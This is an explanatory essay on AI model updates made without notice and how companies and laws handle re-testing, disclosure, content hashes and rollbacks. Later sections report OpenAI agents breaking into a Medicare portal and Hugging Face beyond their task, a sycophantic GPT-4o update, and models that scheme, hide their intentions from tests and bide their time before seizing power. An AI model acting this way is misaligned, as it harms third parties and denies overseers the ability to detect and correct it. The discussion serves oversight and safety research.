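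Anthropic keeps its legal criteria separate from its voluntary policy. It says it meets its duties under SB 53, New York's law and the EU Code through public documents that include a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic therefore might not use the off-cycle rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy to decide whether California requires a report. Calvin objects that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. SB 53 itself requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

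New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, record their tests, and review the protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill brought it close to California's law, so a developer that updates a model will probably have to decide in both states whether it has modified the model substantially.

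A federal law could replace both. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review AI companies and their most advanced models. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model's distribution.

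The described mechanism would trigger an outside review based on time, so it would not by itself make a company test an update before releasing it. Calvin objected that the bill would override state laws such as SB 53. On 18 October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would rewrite that section to leave the states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating how a model is shut down.

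### One update under every rule

A hypothetical update shows how the rules compare. Two months after its last full evaluation and its last published report, a developer further trains its best public model with reinforcement learning to make it more pleasant to use. This takes 0.5% of the original training compute. Scores in mathematics, coding, biology and cybersecurity stay within the margin of error, but the model now challenges a user's false claim in 25% of test conversations, down from 40%. The developer keeps the model's name.

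| Rule | New test required? | New report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Not for this update, but the three-month round is due in a month | No |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Not for this update, but six months of changes would trigger an assessment in four months | Only with that assessment |
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | No | Not off-cycle, but the next Risk Report must cover the model |
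| OpenAI, April 2025 | No, without an unexpectedly significant gain in capability | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No, without new capabilities or a material gain in performance | No |
| EU guidelines | No, as it remains the same model | No, but the documentation must stay up to date |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | The same, or otherwise an update within six months |
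| California, SB 53 | No | Only if the developer's own criteria make the change substantial |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | Probably the same as in California |

No rule clearly requires the developer to test this update before release. The time triggers would eventually require an evaluation, but Anthropic's earlier assessments measured dangerous capabilities and would probably have found nothing wrong. A Risk Report includes evidence about alignment, so it is more likely to reveal the change, but users might have had the model for months by then.

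The EU Code row is the least certain because the same update could require a full assessment from one company and nothing from another, depending on how each had argued that its model's risks were acceptable. A developer that had cited the model's readiness to correct users would have to reassess the risks before release, while one that had relied on the model's limited capabilities would not.

If the run had instead raised the model's effective compute fivefold, Anthropic's old rule would have required a comprehensive assessment, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Code's signatories would all have had strong grounds for one. If it had made the model much more likely to help with biological weapons without changing its knowledge, the Code would very probably have applied, because the developer could no longer rely on refusals as a safeguard. A rule based only on capability would also miss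 that change.

Companies may still test such updates, as OpenAI's review of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. But when a test is optional, the company can also decide afterwards how much weight to give the results.

### The companies' case for discretion

Developers have good reasons for not wanting a full evaluation after every change, including the need to fix problems quickly. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt within hours of concluding that its April 2025 update had made the model too flattering. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a comprehensive assessment was ideally supposed to take about a month. If a law had required an assessment that long before any change to behaviour, OpenAI would have had to leave the flattering model in place or break the law.

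Safety policies can themselves require quick changes. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that it could fix jailbreaks promptly for models that needed stronger safeguards. Its October 2024 plans described retraining classifiers rapidly as people found new attacks, and adjusting the model's prompt if a fix was not ready immediately. If an updated classifier had to go through a month of testing before release, attackers could keep using a working method during that time.

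This argument justifies testing an urgent fix after releasing it, but it is much weaker for planned updates. Nobody would have been harmed if OpenAI had waited a few more weeks to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

A better argument for exempting ordinary updates is the time that evaluations take. OpenAI logged eleven same-name changes in a little over a year. If each had needed a month-long assessment, its evaluators would have spent almost the whole year on them, with little time left for new models or better tests. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem when it had to evaluate every three months. The most informative tests, laboratory trials of biological risk, take so long that the models they examine are replaced before the trials end.

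Repeating the quick tests would not always help. If a model already passes nearly every short biology test, an update that makes it more dangerous can hardly raise its score, so the developer would learn almost nothing from running the tests again.

These costs come mainly from tests of dangerous capabilities. Checking how a model tends to behave can be far cheaper, because a modest set of prompts can reveal a large change from a fixed baseline. Companies can reasonably object to running every test on every update, but cost is a weak excuse for skipping this check.

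Developers also argue that precise rules go out of date. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic later had to adjust its threshold for automated AI research twice. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, after deciding that AI speeding up research should not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant. A numerical trigger would also give a company a reason to keep each update just below the number.

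A rule can specify when a company must test a model without specifying which tests to run. Anthropic's policy from 2024 to early 2026 let staff change the tests but required them to run some after six months of accumulated improvements. Under the current policy, when Anthropic must do an off-cycle analysis depends on its own view of whether a model is significantly more capable.

Anthropic has some safeguards on that judgement. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers only procedure, so a reviewer might find that Anthropic had failed to publish a required analysis, but would not be asked to decide whether an update the company called minor really was minor.

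## Linking a published evaluation to the model being served

Users can rely on a new evaluation only if the developer ran it on the version they are using. Outsiders currently have no way to check this.

A checkable link between the model in a published evaluation and the model the provider serves would work like the chain of custody for evidence in a criminal case. Abraham and Bucknall consider this link established only if the evaluation gives a unique identifier for the model, customers can still use that identifier through the API, and the developer explains its methods well enough for others to repeat the tests. Even then, an outsider testing the model under that identifier would have to trust the provider that it still returns the same model.

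### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In their August 2026 paper, Abraham and Bucknall graded companies on how much they disclose about changes to models after release. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine developers that run their own APIs and seven hosts, such as Amazon and Replicate, which run models made by others. The developers could earn up to 37 points on 29 questions about version names, release notes, retirement policies, safety evaluations and outside testing. The hosts had four questions of their own.

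One rater scored every company, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author audited the evidence but did not rescore the companies, so it is unknown how often a second rater would have disagreed. When every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples. A zero still means only that they found no public evidence, and the company may keep good records internally.

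The nine developers averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Two questions apply only to companies with a chatbot, so Cohere, which sells models to businesses, was scored out of 35. It earned 22 points, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's.

These totals are a poor guide to the chain of custody because they also include points for unrelated practices, such as giving customers long notice before retiring a model. The individual findings are more informative.

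| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Descriptions of behaviour changes by version | 4 of 9 in the paper's text, 3 in its scores |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
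| The exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot running its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these developers test their models and publish the results, but they omit the information that would connect the results to a particular version.

Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it evaluated. It says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released version, although some figures on dangerous capabilities also draw on internal versions. Customers still cannot confirm that the API is using that snapshot, because Anthropic itself supplies the identifier returned with each answer.

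Customers therefore depend on providers' assurances. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster in the API and that the model and its weights were unchanged. On the same day, it slightly shortened Standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, after a similar cut in January, so even a true statement about the weights did not mean that everyone was getting the same service. In August 2024, after complaints about Claude, Anthropic said, in a statement Willison reproduced, that it had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the pipeline that runs it. Both companies may well have been right, but a provider can be sincere and mistaken. In 2025, for example, bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before Anthropic found them.

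Published evaluations are harder to link to the model being served when another company hosts it. Together AI and Groq both offer OpenAI's open model `gpt-oss-120b`, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs the model. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a safety score from one service may not hold on the other. A host may also keep serving a model after its developer has withdrawn it. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Amazon went on serving it until August 2026.

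### GPT-5 and its system card

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show how the link between a published evaluation and the served model fails even for a well-documented model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mainly reports results for `gpt-5-thinking`, which reasons before it answers, and `gpt-5-main`, which answers quickly. An auditor who wants to check those results has to choose among API identifiers such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot it tested.

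The reasoning model's snapshot is probably the version OpenAI tested, but it could be a slightly later one. OpenAI writes in the card that the API gives direct access to this model, and it published the card on 7 August 2025, the date in the snapshot's name.

`gpt-5-main` is harder to trace. A participant in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 vs GPT-5 Chat, what's the difference?* quotes documentation that distinguishes GPT-5 in the API, even with minimal reasoning, from the quick model in ChatGPT. Developers could use the quick model through the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which Kirgis and colleagues tested. The developer Nils Durner inferred that this model was the card's `gpt-5-main` and noticed that, unlike the other GPT-5 models in the API, it had no version.

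According to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5 Chat*, the alias now points to the snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT". An auditor who used the alias after October 2025 would probably have reached a model with extra training from OpenAI in responding to users in distress, which the model described in the card did not have.

OpenAI also wrote in the card that it intended to change the system it had just evaluated. It was continuously training the router that chooses between the quick model and the reasoning model, using signals such as which answers people preferred. It promised to fix how `gpt-5-main` prioritizes instructions, which was sometimes worse than its predecessor's handling. It also promised improvements on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, where `gpt-5-main` scored significantly worse than GPT-4o. If OpenAI kept these promises, some of the card's scores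 became obsolete, but readers cannot tell from the card which version first included the improvements.

The baseline is just as hard to identify. OpenAI measured GPT-5's improvement on sycophancy, both offline and in A/B tests, against "the most recent GPT-4o model" but did not give that model's date. Without knowing which version this was, an outsider cannot use GPT-4o's score as a fixed baseline.

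The `gpt-5-thinking-pro` configuration, which uses additional computing power in parallel on each answer, has no safety scores of its own. OpenAI instead relied on the results for `gpt-5-thinking` as "strong proxies". That may be reasonable for refusals, but extra computing power per answer can also raise a model's capability.

A change in content policy could also change a model's score even if the model stayed the same, because OpenAI's graders used its policies to decide which answers were unsafe. OpenAI applies its usage policies to the whole service, and an outsider cannot tell which revision applied to the evaluated model.

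OpenAI's records only partly link published evaluations to the model ChatGPT serves. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced `chat-latest`, an alias for a current ChatGPT model, and by early November it had updated the snapshot behind the alias four times. It logged the date of each change but named no dated snapshot, so an auditor can tell when the model changed but not which identifier would retrieve the earlier version for comparison.

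### Restrictions on outside testing

Outsiders who cannot confirm which model they are using can at least test it again, but the terms of six of the nine developers may discourage this. Cohere prohibits use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing uses, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

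A vague clause can deter testing even if the provider never enforces it, because researchers need continued access to the model and a university's lawyers may not want to risk a dispute over what the terms mean. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

That case is weak evidence about how a provider would treat a university, because OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic. Researchers also regularly publish tests of these companies' models. The scorecard gives an explicit ban and a broad competition clause the same score of zero, so its figure of six overstates how many developers clearly forbid benchmarking.

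Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing and academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

A safe harbour would protect testers from enforcement of the contract but would not give them the technical access they need. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its most capable model, but it does not provide the model's log-probabilities or let customers set its temperature. Outsiders therefore cannot track log-probabilities or use B3IT, which depends on a low temperature setting. These are the two cheapest ways to detect a change in the model, though outsiders can still compare samples of its text.

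### What a content hash would prove

Hash functions already provide a technical remedy for part of the problem. They turn a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files share a string by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate identifies each deployed version by such a hash and keeps old versions available. A tester can record the hash alongside the results, and someone else can later request the bit-identical version. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that authors publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix its code or update the software it depends on, so a version specifies the code and dependencies as well as the weights.

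Even Replicate does not offer this stability by default for every model. It has more than 100 "official" models that customers can call without specifying a version, and it keeps those models up to date. Replicate promises a stable format for inputs and outputs, but the models' answers may still change.

A developer of closed models could use the same idea without revealing its weights. It would print a hash of the tested weights in the system card and return a hash of the running weights with every API response. If the hashes matched, and the developer was reporting them honestly, the running weights would be identical to the tested ones.

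A matching hash of the weights would not show whether the rest of the system had changed. OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 would have left that hash unchanged, as would a looser safety classifier, a different router or a cut in thinking time. The provider could add a separate hash for each component. Outsiders could then tell that the prompt had changed, but not whether the provider had corrected a typo or removed an important instruction. A continuously trained router would also need a new hash after every adjustment.

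The outsider also has to trust the hash the server returns. A dishonest provider could run one model and report the hash of another. Confirming that the hash matches the running model would require an auditor inside the company, or hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded. Even an unverified hash would have some value, because it would commit the provider to a precise claim that an employee or a regulator could later prove false.

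### Three triggers for disclosure and testing

A hash can reveal that a model has changed, but someone still has to decide what the provider must do in response. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty. The last column shows how they apply to updates from earlier years.

| Trigger | What sets it off | The provider's duty | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | A full new evaluation, and possibly a review of its legal status under the EU's AI Act | DeepSeek's R1-0528 |
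| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Updated documentation | GPT-5.2 Instant's more measured tone, February 2026 |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing time or tokenizer | An entry in a log within a fixed period | The first cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time, January 2026 |

Testers can measure drift by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, so testers can compare the spread of answers before and after an update. They can also check how reliably the model still produces a required format.

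The component trigger is the simplest to apply because the provider knows when it has edited a prompt and does not have to judge whether the edit matters. If changes had to be reported within a week, OpenAI would have had to log its deliberate cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026 by 17 January, rather than on 4 February.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 exposes a gap in the proposal. The new prompt would have set off the component trigger, and the change in manner would probably have set off the drift trigger. But nothing suggests a new dangerous capability or a large change in refusals, so OpenAI would have had to disclose the update but not run a full new evaluation. The capability trigger would have applied only if the fixed safety prompts had also tested for flattery.

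Abraham and Bucknall also do not specify which earlier version a provider should compare each update with. Using the last fully evaluated version would keep small changes from adding up unnoticed.

They concede that any threshold depends on a value judgement about which behaviours matter, and they leave that judgement open. The precision of the available tests also limits the choice. Kaplan's test of harmful requests, for instance, could not reliably detect a change of 5 percentage points, so a regulator that set the threshold at that level would need a much larger test.

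Companies could also train their models to do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders hold some of them in secret, and accept that this would reduce gaming but not end it. Rotation has a drawback, since versions are only comparable if they have been tested on some of the same prompts.

The third objection is the burden on providers. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist the triggers, which would bring more compliance work, more exposure to audits and less freedom to make quick changes. No developer appears to have responded publicly to the scorecard or the proposal.

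In August 2024, OpenAI employee Ted Sanders, whom Willison quotes, gave another reason for the company to say little about updates. He described training as "more discovery than invention" and said OpenAI did not want to create false confidence with a shallow account of how models differed. This is a fair reason to be cautious about describing a model's new behaviour, but it doesn't justify withholding the date of a change or the new version's identifier.

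Voluntary disclosure by AI companies has not steadily improved. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by university researchers, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. New criteria and newly included companies may account for part of the fall.

### The comparison with medical devices

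Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. The closest parallel for software that keeps learning is the predetermined change control plan of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead ask the agency to approve a plan for a range of future changes in advance. For AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will retrain and test the device, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan.

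Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan lets it retrain the software for new scanners if the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients on a fixed test. The company can release a version that detects 93% of strokes and meets the limit on false alarms, but not one that detects 88%. It also can't release a version that looks for tumours as well, because the plan does not cover that use.

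A company has to choose the pass mark for an evaluation before it sees the result. OpenAI had not set one for sycophancy before its April 2025 update. A company could, for example, allow a chatbot's tone to change as long as flattery and refusals stayed within preset limits of a fixed baseline.

The FDA scheme also guards against bio-creep. A competitor that seeks clearance on the grounds that its product resembles an existing device must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one the manufacturer later changed under its plan.

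The comparison fails in several places. A stroke detector has one intended use, while people use a general assistant for almost anything. Doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke, but there is often no agreed correct answer to how strongly an assistant should disagree with its users. Manufacturers must also describe their modifications beforehand in an FDA plan, whereas language model developers often discover what a training run changed only when they test the result.

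The FDA can exempt manufacturers from a new review because the law otherwise requires one. The United States does not generally require developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, so an advance plan would not exempt them from anything. The EU's Code of Practice is a closer starting point, since signatories must reassess a deliberate change before release if it materially undermines their safety case. A company could state in its first Model Report which changes it expects to make and what results would require a new assessment.

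## Whether a quick rollback makes an update a survivable test

Checks before release sometimes fail, as they did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The small-steps view allows for this if people notice the fault and roll back the update before it does irreversible harm. OpenAI withdrew two updates in 2025 that fit this description well.

### Faults that OpenAI caught

OpenAI's response to the sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of how learning from a small failure is supposed to work. The company withdrew the update within days, identified a likely cause and apparently added tests for sycophancy before its next major launch.

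The other withdrawal came six weeks later, when OpenAI rolled back the o4-mini snapshot meant to improve response length. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which are presumably marks that software puts on messages that may break OpenAI's rules.

This case is in some ways more encouraging than the first, because OpenAI did not have to wait for users to post absurd conversations. But its one-sentence log entry doesn't give the size of the increase or the kind of content involved. The model may have become less safe, or answers of a different length may have set off the flags more often. OpenAI could roll the snapshot back without finding out which, since it was giving up only a minor improvement.

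*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a third case, in which OpenAI gave a limited number of staff an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to write new evaluations, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers therefore also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

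All three accounts come from OpenAI and cover only faults it noticed. They show that the company can catch and reverse a bad change, but cannot show how often it fails to.

### The case for frequent small updates

A developer that is going to change a model anyway has good reasons to do it in many small updates. A fault is easier to trace when little else has changed. OpenAI combined several changes in the April 2025 update, and afterwards could say only that each "may have played a part". A small update is also easy to reverse, so a company is less tempted to explain away a warning. And staff get more practice at spotting trouble when they watch a release every few weeks instead of once a year.

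Dividing a change into smaller parts does not by itself reduce the risk. Suppose a developer replaces one large update, which has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault, with ten small ones that each have a 1% chance. The chance of at least one serious fault is still 9.6%. If each training run brings its own surprises, so that the chance per update is 3%, the total rises to 26%. Smaller updates help only if the developer examines the results of each one and learns from them before releasing the next.

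Small faults also take longer to notice. Suppose a chatbot encourages a harmful plan in 5% of the conversations where a user proposes one, and its developer checks one such conversation in every 1,000. The table shows how many conversations the developer would need to check for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate, and how much extra harm the model would do in the meantime. It uses the same sample-size formula as the earlier example of ten updates.

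| Rate after the update | Conversations checked | Conversations in total | Extra harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | About 140 | 140,000 | 14,000 |
| 8% | About 1,060 | 1.06 million | 32,000 |
| 6% | About 8,100 | 8.1 million | 81,000 |

The smallest fault produces almost six times as many extra harmful answers as the largest, because it goes undetected for much longer. This is still not a reason to prefer large updates, because a developer worried about irreversible harm cares most about the worst single failure, which a small change is less likely to cause. A very large service would also collect 8.1 million conversations quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI had plenty of conversations to examine but no measure of sycophancy to apply to them.

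### Faults that stay hidden

The faults of 2025 were survivable because the symptom was visible, someone was looking, the old version still existed, and the harm before the rollback was small enough for society to recover from. If any of these conditions is missing, an update may not be a survivable test, however quickly the company can restore an older model.

Visibility of the fault is the easiest condition to lose. If users like a fault, they rate the model higher, and a company that relies on those ratings will take the fault for an improvement. OpenAI made this mistake with its April 2025 update.

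Other faults appear only in rare situations. If a developer runs 10,000 independent test conversations and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce 30,000 faulty ones. Supporters of gradual deployment can reply that release is a much larger test and will expose what the laboratory missed. This works if someone recognises the faulty conversations and no single one does grave harm, but the second condition fails for a model that very occasionally gives someone real help with a biological weapon, since one such answer could be enough to cause that harm.

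When a model drifts slowly, each version may look fine beside the one before it. Even when someone notices the drift, rolling back the latest update does little. In the earlier example of ten updates, it would only lower the rate of harmful encouragement from 15% to 14%. To return to the original 5%, the developer would have to give up the improvements from all ten. OpenAI faced a mild version of this choice in April 2025, when it rolled GPT-4o back by only one version.

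The hardest fault to see would be in a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak discussed this possibility with other researchers in the comments on his LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He had co-written a paper on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not give it. One of his co-authors warned that as models become more aware of their situation and get more safety training, the rate of observed misbehaviour will by default fall to zero, and "it will seem like progress". Developers also have commercial reasons to train away visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. Such a model could pass its evaluations and A/B tests, and nothing would prompt the company to roll it back.

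### The Medicare breach

A fault can also go unnoticed for weeks even when it would be obvious to anyone who looked. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it took weeks for anyone to find out. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and no silent update is known to have caused the breach.

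The journalist Tom Williams reconstructed the timeline from documents released to the Australian parliament, in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal, between about four and five in the morning, Australian time.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
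- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal had a vulnerability.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email, three months after the breach. OpenAI must have had records of what the agent did, because its staff later found the breach in them, but no person or software was examining those records at the time.

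Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The harm appears to have been slight, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But that was luck, since the portal happened to hold only aggregated statistics, and nobody's response had limited the harm.

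OpenAI's delay was shorter in another case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face about a week earlier. Its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has since said that it improved its monitoring of agents in training.

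### When a rollback comes too late

A developer also needs an earlier model to roll back to. OpenAI removes old models from ChatGPT quite quickly. For example, it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026 and moved existing conversations to newer ones. It may still have the weights, since a company can keep old versions in storage for emergencies. But it would need enough computing capacity to put one back into service, and would have to check that the old model still worked with the current tools and safeguards.

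Developers that publish their weights cannot roll back an update in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. If the company had discovered a dangerous capability a week later, it could have changed its own service and taken down the files, but it could not have recalled copies already downloaded.

Even a perfect rollback only prevents further harm and does not undo what people did on the model's advice or what an agent did on someone else's computer. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update includes no estimate of how many users acted on bad advice while the update was live, so the harm was "limited" only in the sense that society could recover from it, though some individuals may not have. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, while the agent in the Medicare case needed no more than about an hour to act.

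Harm can also occur before release, when there is nothing to roll back. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both happened while OpenAI was training or evaluating its agents. A policy that treats public release as the start of the test would not have covered either breach.

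The updates withdrawn in April and June 2025 were survivable tests, but mainly because of the kind of fault and the kind of system. A chatbot whose manner has obviously changed meets all four conditions, while an agent with access to other people's computers may fail two or three of them, even if the update that caused the fault was just as small.

### Whether the decisive failure would give a warning

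Researchers disagree about whether the most dangerous failures will resemble the ones seen so far. Barak expects that they will, at least for long enough that people can learn from them. His post responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. He mainly objects that they divide AI into safe systems before a threshold and lethal ones after it, when capabilities have grown continuously. He expects failures to grow in size as capabilities do, and does not believe that an alignment method will work one day and fail completely after another 16 hours of training.

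*Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason for this optimism. If progress is continuous, some systems between today's and the most dangerous ones will try to deceive people and do it badly. Developers could study those systems before they have to deal with one that deceives people well.

OpenAI takes a similar position in its 2025 statement on safety, arguing that if AI progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It compares the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected sudden progress saw the release as a setback, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

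Yudkowsky replied to Barak that continuous progress does not remove the problem. Developers can learn from earlier failures, but at some point "failure kills the observer", and the methods they developed before that point have to work after it. In the book's online resources, he and Soares compare this to making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of a country. Bob could first be made mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him. His good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

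Barak answered that there would be many Bobs. AI systems will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, with real consequences each time. For the first warning to be a catastrophe, every one of these systems would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. He added that several companies will be running many copies of each model, and that some would be caught.

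The strength of this last point depends on whether copies give themselves away independently of one another. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1% chance of giving itself away, the chance that all of them would stay hidden would be about 1 in 23,000. But copies of one model share weights and may well make the same choice in the same situation, in which case a thousand copies offer little more protection than one.

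Another participant in the discussion showed how steady growth could produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the example, an AI's chance of successfully seizing power rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act only when it believes the chance has reached 23%. For the first 22 days, a developer comparing each day's version with the last would see a tiny gain in capability and no misconduct. The developer might try to trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acted on day 18, but that test would carry an 18% risk of disaster. Barak objected that the example assumes a single AI that cares only about escaping and taking over.

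One commenter thought researchers would probably be able to study scheming in advance, but described how this could go wrong. Models above a certain level of capability might hide their scheming reliably, while a takeover would become possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers that were bad at hiding, and would have to hope that what they learned applied to the others. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest problems to study, but thought current models could still teach researchers something useful, even if the lesson was that the problem gets worse with scale.

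Yudkowsky and Soares are also pessimistic about how people would respond to warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to the book, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the early signs may be easy to dismiss. Each slightly worse incident will seem like old news. They write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", and that if there is a clear disaster, it will probably come from a much less capable AI. Companies may then draw the wrong lesson, for instance that the next model needs to be smarter.

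They contrast AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to work out the probable cause and change the design. They think AI companies instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. They point out that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after the GPT-4o episode.

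The GPT-4o case partly supports them, since OpenAI's explanation was tentative and the version it restored was also sycophantic. But Barak is right that such behaviour is often less mysterious than the book suggests. He notes, for example, that rewarding a model for pleasing users can produce it, and OpenAI identified a reward of this kind. That gave OpenAI enough information to work on the problem, and GPT-5 flattered users less, although nobody had traced the behaviour through the network as NASA's engineers traced the fire.

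The incidents of 2026 fit Barak's expectation that failures will grow in size before any catastrophe. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told reporters that the Medicare breach appeared to be "a significant escalation in seriousness" from other recent cases. OpenAI's pause in access to its long-running model shows that a company will sometimes act on a warning. But Barak's argument holds only if people notice each failure in time to act on it, and noticing the Medicare breach took almost eight weeks.

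None of this evidence tests Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim, which concerns an AI that can hide its intentions and could win if it acted. GPT-4o and o4-mini, the systems with the faults, could do neither. A Lawfare review of the book treats what will happen before the first superhuman AI as an open question and calls the book's thesis unproven. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Barak accepts that methods must carry over to more dangerous systems and disagrees mainly about how likely they are to do so. Barak believes humanity will have many chances to get AI safety right, but that it is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

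His co-author on the scheming paper asked how the strategy would apply to a model that was almost able to carry out AI research without people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for halting development if a model becomes fully able to do so before the company has specified adequate safeguards. The co-author doubted that a company could risk releasing a model just below that level and looking for failures in the real world. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI also accepts that ordinary release may one day be too risky. It suggests testing such models in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies they develop.
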